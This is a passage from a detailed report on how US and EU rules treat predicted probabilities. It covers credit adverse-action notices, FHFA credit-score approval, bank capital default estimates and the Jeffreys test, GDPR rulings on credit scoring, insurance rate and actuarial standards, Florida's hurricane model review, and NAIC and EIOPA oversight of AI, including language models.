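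The condition on data is the hardest to meet because the developer trained the language model on broad text, not on a comparison of applicants who repaid with applicants who did not. Adding a few dozen past loans to the prompt would hardly change that. The lender would have a better case if it ran the model on several thousand past applications and fitted a recalibration equation to the outcomes. The final estimates would then depend on a comparison of real borrowers, although the ranking of applicants would still come mostly from the language model. No US court or regulator appears to have decided whether such recalibration would meet the condition.

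Whether the model meets the condition about purpose depends on what counts as the system. The supplier built the language model for many uses, but the lender wrote the prompt and chose the threshold to assess borrowers. Counting the prompt and threshold as part of the system seems more natural, because the regulation defines a system by its role in determining who is creditworthy.

The lender can validate the estimates by accepted statistical methods, comparing them with outcomes as it would for any other model. It is more doubtful that the estimates were developed by such methods, because staff often revise a prompt until the results look good on a set of test cases, and the final prompt may then suit those cases better than new ones. The lender would need to test the final prompt on a separate set of loans that nobody used while writing it.

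The lender could also revalidate the model periodically, but it would have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changed the model.

A language model that a lender prompts without recalibrating is therefore almost certainly a judgmental system. This makes it important to keep age out of the estimate, which is harder than with a scorecard. A ten-variable scorecard uses only those variables, while a language model may respond to anything in the file that suggests age, such as a graduation year, a pension or a reference to grandchildren. Telling the model to ignore age is weak evidence that it does. The lender could remove such details, or change them in a sample of applications and check whether the estimates change.

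The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, removed disparate impact claims under the act but left the four conditions unchanged. The rule took effect on July 21, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by the GAO, the federal audit office.

### Reasons for a refusal

A lender that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving the completed application. For consumer loans, the notice must be in writing and either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them within 60 days. The CFPB does not accept a statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, or that the refusal followed the lender's internal policy. "Your estimated default probability was 12%" would presumably fail too, because it reports the result without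 the facts behind it.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the notice rules, requires a lender's stated reasons to describe accurately the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repayment. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB considers it unlikely that giving more than four reasons would help the applicant.

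With a points-based scorecard, a lender can find the reasons by arithmetic. One method that the CFPB accepts compares the refused applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent missed payments | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Income | 40 | 45 | 5 |

Here the notice would list missed payments first and length of residence second. The lender may instead compare the applicant with everyone who applied, or use any method that gives substantially similar results.

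In a judgmental system, the reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the decision-maker actually reviewed. If a lender uses both a score and human judgment, the reasons come from whichever part the applicant failed. If the score falls in a gray band and a loan officer then refuses the applicant, the reasons come from both. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that bought a credit score to disclose the factors that lowered it, but disclosing them does not satisfy Regulation B's separate requirement to give reasons for the decision.

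A language model doesn't assign points to each fact for the lender to compare. It can list reasons for its estimate, but a plausible list may not match what produced the estimate. The lender could test the list by changing one fact at a time, such as removing the missed payments, and asking again. If the estimate falls from 12% to 6%, missed payments were probably a principal reason. If it stays near 12%, the lender should not put them in the notice. Facts can also matter in combination, so testing them one at a time will sometimes miss the reason.

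The CFPB used to address complex software directly. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders had to give refused applicants specific reasons, even when their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders that use AI not to pick reasons from the agency's sample form unless those were the real ones.

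The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, along with a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency said it would issue guidance only where necessary and where it reduced compliance burdens. It added that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final".

Despite the withdrawals, the regulation and the official interpretation still require lenders to give refused applicants accurate reasons, and the 2026 rule did not amend the notice provisions. However, the CFPB also announced that it was cutting back its enforcement, so a lender that sends generic reasons is now less likely to face action from the agency. State officials and applicants can still sue the lender.

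### How Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac choose a credit score

Regulation B lets each lender choose its own score. In the mortgage market, much of that choice is made by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-controlled companies that buy home loans from lenders. If they require a credit score for the loans they buy, it must come from a model they have approved under *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (2019), a rule issued by their supervisor, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). Few other public rules set out a purchasing test for a risk score in such detail.

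| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Solicitation | The company publishes its terms after the FHFA approves them | At least 90 days' notice |
| Application | The developer pays a fee, certifies that the model meets fair lending conditions, and shows that lenders already use the score | First reply within 60 days |
| Credit score assessment | The company or an independent tester checks accuracy, reliability and integrity | 180 days, plus up to 60 |
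| Business assessment | The company examines the score in its own systems, along with fair lending, costs, competition and the supplier's standing | 240 days |
| Decision | The FHFA approves or rejects the company's proposed answer | 45 days, unless extended |

Even without extensions, the last three stages can take 465 days.

The FHFA considers a score accurate if it ranks borrowers correctly by risk. A new score must do this better than any score the company already requires. Reliability means staying accurate through the economic cycle, and the tester must demonstrate this for at least two points in the cycle. Integrity means that the model uses relevant data that reasonably cover the borrower's credit history and finances.

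None of these criteria tests calibration, so the companies still have to work out what default probability each score stands for. The test is still demanding because it uses the buyer's own loans, includes subgroups of them, covers more than one economic period and compares the new product with the old one. A hospital or insurer could copy those features and add a calibration test.

The developer of a language model would struggle to get through the application stage, because it has to certify that it used no characteristic based directly on a protected class, or highly correlated solely with one, in developing the model. It is hard to see how anyone could certify that about a model trained on a large part of the internet. However, the rule allows pilot programs with unapproved models if the FHFA agrees.

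The FHFA announced in 2022 that it had approved two scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, to replace the older "classic" FICO score, but putting them into use has taken much longer. On July 1, 2026, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released past scores from both models, covering about 2013 to 2025, so that others could test them (Nunes, 2026, *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac release FICO 10T credit score data*). A lender can use this data to compare the models before choosing one. If it also has the loan outcomes, it can compare the default rate at each score.

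In September the FHFA ended a limited rollout of VantageScore 4.0 and opened it to every lender that sells loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (Liezel Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). By that month, 37% of applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system included a VantageScore (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*). FICO 10T is further behind, and the FHFA now aims to roll it out fully by September 2028 (Liezel Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*).

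The companies also now price loans with a VantageScore 4.0 and loans with a classic FICO score the same way (Sinnock, 2026, *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*). Calibration matters here because, if 700 on one score goes with a 2% default rate and 700 on the other with 3%, a lender that can choose between them has a reason to submit whichever makes the borrower look less risky.

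### Default probabilities in bank capital rules

Bank capital rules do concern the level of the estimate. Capital is the money from shareholders and certain other investors that absorbs a bank's losses, and supervisors set a minimum. Under the Basel standards, a bank can calculate part of that minimum from its own default probabilities if its supervisor permits it, so it has an incentive to estimate them low.

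For an ordinary consumer loan on which the bank expects to lose 60% of the balance if the borrower defaults, the Basel formula sets the minimum capital at about €6.20 per €100 lent when the default probability is 2%, and about €6.80 when it is 3.2%.

The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation prescribes how banks estimate a borrower's probability of default. The bank uses a model or its staff's judgment to sort borrowers into grades of similar risk. It then gives each grade a probability based on that grade's long-run average one-year default rate. A borrower counts as in default when a material payment is more than 90 days late or the bank considers full repayment unlikely. The United Kingdom kept the same basic method when it left the EU.

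Suppose that over ten years a grade had default rates of 1.0%, 1.2%, 1.1%, 1.5%, 3.9%, 3.3%, 2.0%, 1.4%, 1.2% and 1.4%. The average is 1.8%. A bank that used only the last three years would get 1.3% and would hold too little capital when the next recession came. The regulation requires at least five years of data from at least one source. The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes detailed standards for EU banks. Its 2017 guidelines on estimating default probabilities add that the period should reflect the likely range of good and bad years. If the period does not, the bank has to adjust the average.

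The bank then adds a margin of conservatism to the estimate for each of the three sources of error that the EBA identifies. In this grade, the bank might add 0.05 percentage points for missing records, 0.05 because it has since loosened its lending standards, and 0.10 for statistical uncertainty from the limited number of borrowers. The final estimate would then be 2.0%.

This number is deliberately a little too high on average, and it is not a forecast for next year. Fewer than 2% of the grade will default in a calm year, and more will in a recession. That suits a capital requirement, which should not fall sharply in good times, but it can mislead a loan officer. If an applicant's best estimate is 9.5% and the margin raises it to 10.5%, a lender with a 10% threshold refuses a loan it would expect to profit from. Under the EU rules, a bank should use its ratings and default estimates in approving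 loans and managing risk as well as in calculating capital. It may use different estimates for different purposes if it documents the differences and they are reasonable.

### The Jeffreys test

Banks must regularly compare each grade's estimate with the defaults that follow. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, specifies a statistical test for this, the Jeffreys test, in its 2019 instructions for reporting validation results.

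Suppose the grade has 500 borrowers at the start of the year, and 16 of them default. The bank expected ten. The observed rate is 3.2%, but chance alone could have produced some of the excess. The test starts from a prior distribution, which describes what is known about the true default rate before seeing the year's results. Jeffreys's choice, Beta(0.5, 0.5), carries about as much information as a single borrower. With N borrowers and D defaults, the updated distribution is

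true default rate ~ Beta(D + 0.5, N − D + 0.5) = Beta(16.5, 484.5)

which has an average of 16.5/501, or 3.3%. The test result is the share of this distribution at or below the bank's estimate:

P(true rate ≤ 0.02) ≈ 0.035

Given the year's defaults, there is only about a 3.5% chance that the true rate is 2% or less, so the estimate fails at the common cutoff of 5%. With 15 defaults, the chance would have been about 6%, and the estimate would have passed.

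The test detects only estimates that are too low. A grade with two defaults would pass easily, although its estimate might be much too high. That is reasonable for a supervisor worried about capital, but a lender also loses money by refusing people who would have repaid, so the lender needs a test that detects estimates that are too high as well.

Passing the test is weak evidence that the estimate is right when a grade has few borrowers. If the true default rate were 3% instead of the estimated 2%, a grade of 500 borrowers would produce 16 or more defaults only about 43% of the time, so the test would miss the error in most years. With 160 defaults among 5,000 borrowers, the observed rate would be 3.2%, the same as with 16 among 500, but the probability of seeing that many defaults if the estimate were right would be practically zero.

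The calculation also assumes that borrowers default independently. In a recession many default together, so a sound long-run estimate can fail the test badly for a year or two. In the ten-year history above, the grade would have failed in the year when 3.9% of borrowers defaulted, even though that year is included in the average. A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate, and the bank should look at several years of results before it changes the estimate.

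### Machine learning in capital models

The ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. It accepts these techniques in capital models, but expects banks to be able to explain them adequately and to show that their performance justifies their complexity. In 2023, the EBA similarly recommended that staff understand how the model works and that banks avoid unnecessary complexity. A bank that gains 0.002 in AUC from a model with thousands of parameters would have trouble meeting these expectations.

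A bank that follows the two-step method would never put a language model's "8%" into the capital formula. At most, it would use the answer to help sort borrowers into grades, and it would take each grade's probability from its own default history. An overconfident language model could then do less harm, as long as it ranked borrowers well and consistently.

Even this would be difficult. The EU regulation requires the data behind a model to be representative of the bank's borrowers, which a bank cannot check for a language model's training text. The bank could run the model on files from 2019 to see how its grades would have performed, but a model trained on later text has information about the pandemic that no lender had at the time. The bank also needs its supervisor's permission for material changes to a rating system, so it could not accept a supplier's new version automatically.

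### SCHUFA

EU data protection law limits what lenders and credit agencies can do with an estimate about a person. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

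SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, sells banks estimates of the probability that a person will repay. A bank refused an applicant a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, the agency outlined its scoring method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

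The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing a probability value is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that value when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The judges were concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant could then demand an explanation only from the bank, which usually does not know how the agency calculated the score. The agency does know, but would owe no explanation under the rules on automated decisions.

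The ruling does not quantify "draws strongly". A bank that refuses everyone above a 10% default probability clearly meets the test. The case is less clear if loan officers also study income and savings and approve a third of the applicants above 10%. A bank can at least measure how much it relies on the estimate by recording how often its staff depart from it and why. If they do so for one applicant in 500, the bank will find it hard to argue that people make the decisions.

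The same reasoning could apply to a language model. If a loan officer asks for a probability and always follows it, the officer's signature adds little, and the estimate is in effect the decision. (Separately, the EU's AI Act classifies the use of AI to assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk.)

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The SCHUFA ruling did not settle how much explanation a person can demand. The Court of Justice addressed this in February 2025, in a case where a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month mobile contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

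The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that the customer must receive a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

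For a borrower, this could mean an explanation such as "With €300 more monthly income, your estimate would have been 9% instead of 12%, and we would have approved the loan." Under Regulation B, an American lender could write only "income". The European explanation is more useful to someone who wants to reapply.

A lender can produce such statements for a language model by changing the income in the application and asking again. Because the model's answers can vary from run to run, the lender would have to submit both the original and the changed application many times and compare the averages. It would also have to use the model version that made the original decision, so it needs to keep access to that version or at least generate the comparisons when it refuses the loan.

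The court held that a supplier that considers the information a trade secret must still give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests in the particular case. Before buying, a lender should make sure that its supplier can comply.

These rulings do not bind British courts, since they date from after Brexit. The UK has also loosened its own rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most solely automated decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive data. People can still obtain information about a significant decision, contest it and ask for human intervention.

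### The new Consumer Credit Directive

Since November 20, 2026, EU countries have had to apply national laws implementing the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" arrangements that the previous directive left out.

Before lending, a creditor must thoroughly assess whether the consumer can repay, in the consumer's interest as well as its own. It may lend only if the result indicates that the consumer is likely to meet the obligations. The directive does not set a numerical threshold for "likely". A high interest rate can make a loan with a 30% default probability profitable, but a creditor that relied on profitability alone would ignore the consumer's interest.

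The assessment must use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. Creditors may not use sensitive data, such as health information, or take information from social networks. A lender that gives a language model access to web search would have to restrict what the model can look up. The lender would also have to check ordinary documents for sensitive facts, such as payments to a clinic on a bank statement.

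If the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, a chance to respond, and a review of the assessment and the decision. A creditor that rejects an application based on automated processing must tell the consumer this and explain how to contest the result.

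Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, while the directive's rights apply whenever the assessment "involves" such processing. If a loan officer reads the file, asks a language model for a default probability and then makes up their own mind, the decision may fall outside Article 22, but the applicant would still have a right to an explanation and a review under the directive. The reviewer would need the income and expense records and the authority to overturn the refusal, because asking the same model again would not be a human review.

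## What does insurance require of a predicted loss?

A lender can often work with one prediction, but an insurer needs two: how likely a customer is to claim, and how much a claim will cost. Suppose a home insurer estimates that a house has a 5% chance of a claim next year and that an average claim costs $12,000. The expected loss is 0.05 × $12,000, or $600. The insurer also spends $60 a year on running the policy, pays 20% of the premium in commissions and taxes, and wants to keep 5% as profit. Its price is

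premium = (expected loss + fixed expenses) / (1 − variable expenses − profit) = ($600 + $60) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) = $880

Actuaries usually get the 5% from a generalized linear model (GLM), a form of regression in which, for pricing, each characteristic typically multiplies a starting value. Here a house might start at 4%, and a roof more than 20 years old would multiply that by 1.25. (Strictly, the model predicts the number of claims, since a household can claim twice, but for rare claims the two figures are nearly the same.)

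If the true chance of a claim is 6%, the insurer loses $76 on each policy and should have charged $1,040. Each percentage point of claim probability changes the correct premium by $160, so errors matter at every probability for an insurer, as they do for a lender that prices by risk.

Ranking power also matters because competition can leave an insurer with the riskier houses, which actuaries call adverse selection. Suppose the 5% is an average of houses at 3% and houses at 7%, and a rival can tell them apart. The rival offers the safer owners $560 and they leave. The first insurer keeps the houses at 7% and loses $196 on each, although its estimate was right on average when it set the price.

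### The three-part test for US rates

States regulate insurance prices in the United States, and most require that rates for property and casualty insurance (mainly homes, cars and liability) not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The wording comes from model laws of the 1940s, which the states adopted after Congress left insurance regulation to them.

In the example, a premium of $700 would be inadequate, because the insurer would lose $100 a policy. Claims may come years after customers pay, and an insurer that charges too little may fail before then. A premium of $1,200 would leave a profit of 25%, which a regulator could well call excessive. Customers can't easily judge whether a premium is too high, and many must buy insurance anyway, since the law requires car insurance and mortgage lenders require home insurance. Rates are unfairly discriminatory if the differences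 between them don't reflect differences in expected costs, for instance if two owners with the same expected loss and expenses pay $880 and $1,040.

The first two limits nearly require predicted losses to be calibrated on average, and the third nearly requires them to be calibrated within each class of customer. States also ban or restrict the use of particular characteristics, and Colorado and New York have added rules on unfair discrimination by algorithms.

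Insurers show that they meet the test in rate filings. In some states the regulator has to approve a rate before the insurer uses it. In others the insurer may start charging the rate as soon as it files, or file afterwards. A filing typically contains past losses, expected trends, expenses and the factor for each characteristic. If a model produced the factors, the regulator may ask for its data, its variables and its results on policies the developer held back. A common exhibit sorts those policies into ten groups by predicted loss and compares each group's predicted and actual losses, much like a reliability diagram in dollars.

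California requires prior approval of insurance rate changes, and approval can take months. In October 2026, the state added an optional review by its insurance department before an insurer formally applies for a rate change (Insurance Journal, *California Adds Voluntary Review Before Insurers File Rate Applications*, 2026).

### What an actuary must show about a risk class

Most filings involve an actuary, who has professional duties of their own. The Actuarial Standards Board writes the standards of practice (ASOPs) for US actuaries, and its *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12* (2005) covers risk classification, the sorting of customers into groups that pay different prices. Under it, an actuary should select characteristics that are related to expected outcomes, but doesn't have to prove that they cause those outcomes. For example, an actuary may use roof age even if old roofs go with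 more claims partly because their owners also neglect the plumbing.

The Actuarial Standards Board has been revising this standard. It took comments on its proposal, *Risk Classification*, until May 2024, and its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows a task force still working on the revision, so the 2005 text remains the reference point. The draft would keep the position on causes but call for a rational explanation that the relationship is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary". It would also have actuaries consider unintended bias and understand how the law defines protected classes and treats such bias.

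Two other requirements in the draft affect the use of language models. Actuaries would have to consider whether a characteristic can be determined objectively. The board says "blindness" may not meet this test, while vision corrected to no better than 20/100 comes closer. A language model's impression from an inspection report that a house "looks well maintained" would be closer to the "blindness" example. Actuaries would also have to disclose the characteristics they selected. If a claim probability came from a general language model, an actuary could list what was in the prompt, but not which parts of it the model used.

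The board justifies classification largely as a way to prevent adverse selection. It cites the assessment societies, early life insurance schemes that charged members without regard to age and later failed.

### Relying on someone else's model

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, in effect since October 2020, covers models of all kinds. An actuary has to understand a model's purpose and judge whether its structure and data suit that purpose, including whether it has a material risk of overfitting (matching the development data so closely that it predicts new cases worse). The actuary also has to test the model and validate its output. Depending on the purpose, this may mean comparing the output with historical results or with another model's output, checking it on held-back data, or varying the key assumptions.

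Many insurers buy models whose workings they can't fully see. An actuary who relies on one must disclose how far they rely on it and make a reasonable attempt to understand, at a basic level, what the developer built it for, how it generally works, what its results are most sensitive to, and where it is strong or weak. The actuary should also make practical efforts to follow the rest of the standard, so they still have a duty to validate the model even if the supplier keeps its workings secret.

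The first item counts against using a general language model to estimate claims, since the developer built it for many purposes and probably not for that one. The actuary can more easily check the model's sensitivities, by rewording the question or reordering the facts and recording how much the estimate changes, and validate the model by testing it on past policies, as a bank would on past loans.

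The standard's definition of output includes data or assumptions used in other models. An actuary who sets prices using roof ages that a language model extracted from inspection reports should therefore validate those ages too, if errors in them would matter. But the standard binds only actuaries, so it doesn't cover an underwriter (the employee who accepts or declines applicants) who asks a chatbot about a house.

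The board began this work in the late 1990s because actuaries were setting prices with earthquake and hurricane models that other specialists had built. Its first response, in 2000, was a separate standard for property and casualty actuaries using models outside their expertise. By then, Florida had assigned a public body to examine the models themselves.

### Florida's public test for hurricane models

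Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992 and made several insurers insolvent. Insurers had based their rates largely on losses from recent decades, which had few severe storms. Simulation models were an alternative, but they were trade secrets, their estimates differed, and regulators had no good way to judge them. In 1995 the state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology. Its twelve members include actuaries, a meteorologist, a statistician, a computer specialist, a structural engineer and the state's insurance consumer advocate.

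A hurricane model simulates many thousands of years of storms, based on the historical record. For each storm it calculates the wind at each house, converts wind speed into damage and applies the policy's deductible. The average over all the years is the expected annual loss. If a house insured for $400,000 has a 2% chance a year of hurricane damage, and the damage averages 10% of its value, the expected loss is $800. The simulation also gives the probability that an insurer's total losses in a year will exceed any given amount, so the insurer can find the loss that has a 1% chance of being exceeded.

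Thirty years of outcomes can barely distinguish a model that correctly puts the annual chance of a loss at 1% from one that gives 1% when the true chance is 2%. The probability of at least one such loss in that time is 26% in the first case and 45% in the second. The Commission therefore tests the model's components and how the developer built it, as well as its results.

| Group of standards | Example of a requirement |
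|---|---|
| General | The weather, damage and actuarial components must each be sound, without one making up for bias in another |
| Meteorological | Simulated storms must be consistent with the official hurricane record since 1900 |
| Statistical | The model must reproduce insurers' actual losses from past hurricanes without bias |
| Vulnerability | Damage estimates must rest on sources such as engineering, tests and claims data, and reflect protection such as shutters |
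| Actuarial | Expected losses must fall as the deductible rises, and may not rise with better construction |
| Computer and information | Any change that alters a Florida loss estimate requires a new version number |

The general requirement addresses errors that cancel each other out. A model that overestimates the number of storms and underestimates the damage per storm could match past total losses and still be wrong about the losses for a new, stronger house.

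Developers submit results in prescribed forms, including expected losses for standard houses in each ZIP code, so the Commission can compare models on the same cases. In the sensitivity tests, they vary inputs such as a storm's central pressure and forward speed to find which most affect the loss. In the uncertainty tests, they calculate how much of the spread in losses comes from each input. They also have to show that random error from the simulation is negligible in every county. If storms damage a county once in 50 years on average, 1,000 simulated years contain about 20 damaging storms, and chance alone would move that number by about 22%. Simulating 100,000 years would reduce that variation to about 2%.

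The Commission also sends a professional team to the developer's offices: an actuary, a statistician, a meteorologist, a structural engineer and a computer scientist. They spend several days questioning staff, reading code and checking calculations, and may see trade secrets that the developer leaves out of its public submission. The team reports whether it could verify each standard, but the Commission decides whether the model meets them. A model has to meet every standard, so excellent meteorology can't make up for poor version control.

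Acceptance is temporary. State law requires the Commission to revise its hurricane standards every odd-numbered year, after which developers submit their models again. An insurer may use a model in a rate filing for up to 120 days after the model's acceptance expires. Insurers may not modify an accepted model's results, so they cannot raise the estimates wherever they want higher rates.

Insurers can still choose among the accepted models, which often disagree about the same house. An insurer that wants a higher rate has a reason to pick the model that predicts higher losses. Florida partly addresses this with a public hurricane model, built at Florida International University with state funding, which the regulator can use for comparison.

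The Commission also has to decide how much to rely on the historical record. In 2006, after two very destructive seasons, the modeling company RMS raised its estimates of storm frequency for the next five years, which increased modeled losses by about 40% across Florida and the Gulf Coast. Insurers had to keep using a version based on the long-term record in Florida rate filings. No hurricane then made landfall in the state until 2016. That counts against the higher forecast, but it doesn't prove the long-term record is the right basis in a warming climate.

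The process works partly because there are only a handful of hurricane models and each has one purpose. A general language model could not pass the current process, because nobody could divide the model into separate components for claims and damage and verify each.

### The NAIC's model bulletin

The Florida Commission reviews flood models similarly, but most insurance models face no comparable public examination. For AI in general, state regulators have mostly chosen to examine the insurer's controls. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin, a text that each state's insurance department can issue as its own. According to Carrier Management (2023), regulators want decisions made or supported by AI to be accurate and to comply with unfair trade practice laws, and the bulletin lists documents they may request in an investigation or examination.

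The bulletin calls for a written program covering governance, risk controls, testing and suppliers. It also calls for insurers to seek contract terms that give them audit rights and require suppliers to cooperate with regulators. It sets no numerical standard for accuracy.

Twenty-five states had adopted it by June 2026, according to Fred Karlinsky, a lawyer who spoke on a panel recorded in the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026). His figure is not an official count. California is considering whether it needs more safeguards or guidance. It is holding a public workshop on December 15 and surveying insurers about their AI, with answers due on December 30, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

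### The evaluation tool

A written program may not change what an insurer does, so the NAIC has been developing a set of questions for examiners. Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began testing it in March 2026. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the NAIC first called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool but renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to make clear that it creates no new law, certification or rating.

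Draft 5.0 appears in the papers of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). It has four parts:

- Exhibit A counts the insurer's AI systems and models by activity, such as underwriting, ratemaking and claims.
- Exhibit B covers the insurer's AI program, including how it tests suppliers' systems.
- Exhibit C asks about each high-risk model: its version, purpose, limitations, last test date, accuracy and drift, and how the insurer validated it before use.
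- Exhibit D asks which data the model uses and where they come from, from roof photographs to credit information.

The draft counts GLMs as machine learning, so it covers the ordinary pricing model in the example. Industry representatives had asked in June whether simpler predictive models would be in scope. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* described the September version as widening the pilot. In Exhibit A, insurers would count GLMs, generative or agentic models, and other models separately. Regulators would then learn how many generative models insurers use in pricing, which nobody seems to know now. The NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a staff summary of the changes, says regulators would also ask for a model inventory.

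Exhibit C doesn't mention calibration. An insurer could answer the question about accuracy with an AUC, which doesn't measure whether losses occur in about 5% of the cases given a 5% probability. An examiner who knows to ask about calibration can do so in a follow-up question.

The working group planned two rounds of public comment and a vote at the NAIC's fall meeting in November 2026.

### Suppliers of data and models

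An insurer that buys a model may not know the answers to an examiner's questions about it. The NAIC (2025) recorded a case in which a supplier provided missing information only after regulators had drafted a bulletin telling insurers to stop using its model. Such problems are most common in property and casualty rate filings.

The first proposed remedy, the NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), covered suppliers of data and models for pricing, underwriting, claims, marketing and fraud detection, among other functions. It applied to life and health insurance as well as property and casualty, and would have required suppliers to register with state insurance departments (NAIC, March 2026). ACLI, the life insurers' association, objected that it was unclear what regulatory gap the plan would fill, and wanted registration to be optional and limited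 to suppliers of AI models.

In July the NAIC (2026) published a much narrower draft that covers only property and casualty pricing and underwriting. The draft would encourage suppliers to join a shared registry, describe how they govern their data and models, and list the insurers that buy from them. Suppliers that joined would commit to answering regulators within set times.

This framework drew eleven comment letters. Some commenters questioned whether registration was really voluntary if regulators could restrict the use of suppliers that stayed out. Others worried about confidentiality, certifying compliance that a supplier can't control, and how to define a "material change" to a model. Florida's hurricane rule on version numbers avoids that last problem because any change in a loss estimate counts. That rule would be very strict for a language model, since almost every update changes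 some answers. The working group hoped to have the framework ready for adoption in November as well.

### Europe's opinion on AI governance

The EU's AI Act treats AI used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk. For most other insurance uses, the main guide is an opinion that the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published in August 2025. It is addressed to national supervisors and adds no new obligations. In it, EIOPA explains how existing insurance law, such as the rules on governance, data quality and treating customers fairly, applies when an insurer uses AI.

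The insurer first assesses the risk of each use by considering how many customers the system affects, how sensitive the data are, how independently the system acts, and how an error could affect customers or the insurer's finances. It then chooses measures in proportion to that risk, covering fairness, data, record-keeping, explanations, human oversight, accuracy and security. A model that sets home insurance prices for a million households would need regular performance tests and detailed records, while a tool that sorts incoming mail would need few measures.

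EIOPA accepts that some models are hard to explain and allows insurers to compensate with other safeguards, such as closer human oversight. Insurers remain responsible for systems they buy, and if the supplier won't disclose enough, they should obtain assurance in other ways, such as contract terms, audits or their own tests. Like the NAIC, EIOPA leaves the insurer to decide how accurate a model must be. Two years after publishing the opinion, EIOPA plans to look at how supervisors have applied it.

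### What language models do in underwriting

In the documented cases, insurers use language models in underwriting mostly to supply facts to the people and models that make the estimate. Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best told the NAIC working group in August 2026 that underwriting AI usually turns unstructured data, such as documents and emails, into structured data. Insurers typically told him that they don't use AI for underwriting, or that they monitor it if they do. His account rests on conversations, because AM Best doesn't collect this information systematically.

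Jim DeMarco of Microsoft, which sells such tools, gave the NAIC a similar list of established uses: searching documents, processing them, and guiding underwriters and claims staff. He also reported growing interest in underwriting with no human step, and said that an insurer in Spain had sold a policy entirely through ChatGPT. He described this as a change in distribution, so the price presumably came from the insurer's own system.

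Individual companies describe much the same division of labor, and none of the following accounts has a general language model producing the claim probability. AIG's chief executive, Peter Zaffino, said in 2025 that a system using Anthropic's Claude had sped up the review of applications more than fivefold and raised the accuracy of the collected data from about 75% to over 90%. At Hiscox, a Google model extracts details from brokers' emails about terrorism and sabotage cover, and these details then go into the insurer's own pricing. Swiss Re offers life underwriters an assistant that answers questions from its underwriting manual. The assistant may return a risk rating, but Swiss Re's specialists set that rating when they wrote the manual.

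Extraction errors still affect the premium. If the model reads a 25-year-old roof as five years old, the probability for the house in the example falls from 5% to 4% and the premium from $880 to $720. If it makes this error on 1,000 of 10,000 old roofs, the insurer undercharges by $160,000 a year. These errors are much easier to find than a wrong probability, because staff can check a sample of the extracted ages against the documents the same day instead of waiting a year for claims.

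The NAIC's draft may miss them, though. It counts a model as having direct consumer impact if the model automates a decision or suggests an answer to the person deciding. It classes a model that only provides information as "support". An insurer could class its roof-reading model as support and leave it out of the count, while a model that suggested a 5% claim probability to an underwriter would be counted.

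## What does medicine require of a clinical risk score?

Researchers broadly agree on the sequence of studies that a clinical risk score should go through, from development to use in patient care. The law requires only some of these studies, and only from some suppliers. Hospitals have to request the remaining evidence from suppliers or produce it themselves.

### From the development data to the ward

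Suppose a company sells a deterioration score. At the end of a patient's first day in hospital, the software estimates the chance that the patient will die or need intensive care within the next 48 hours. The hospital plans to send a team of senior nurses to every patient who scores above 10%.

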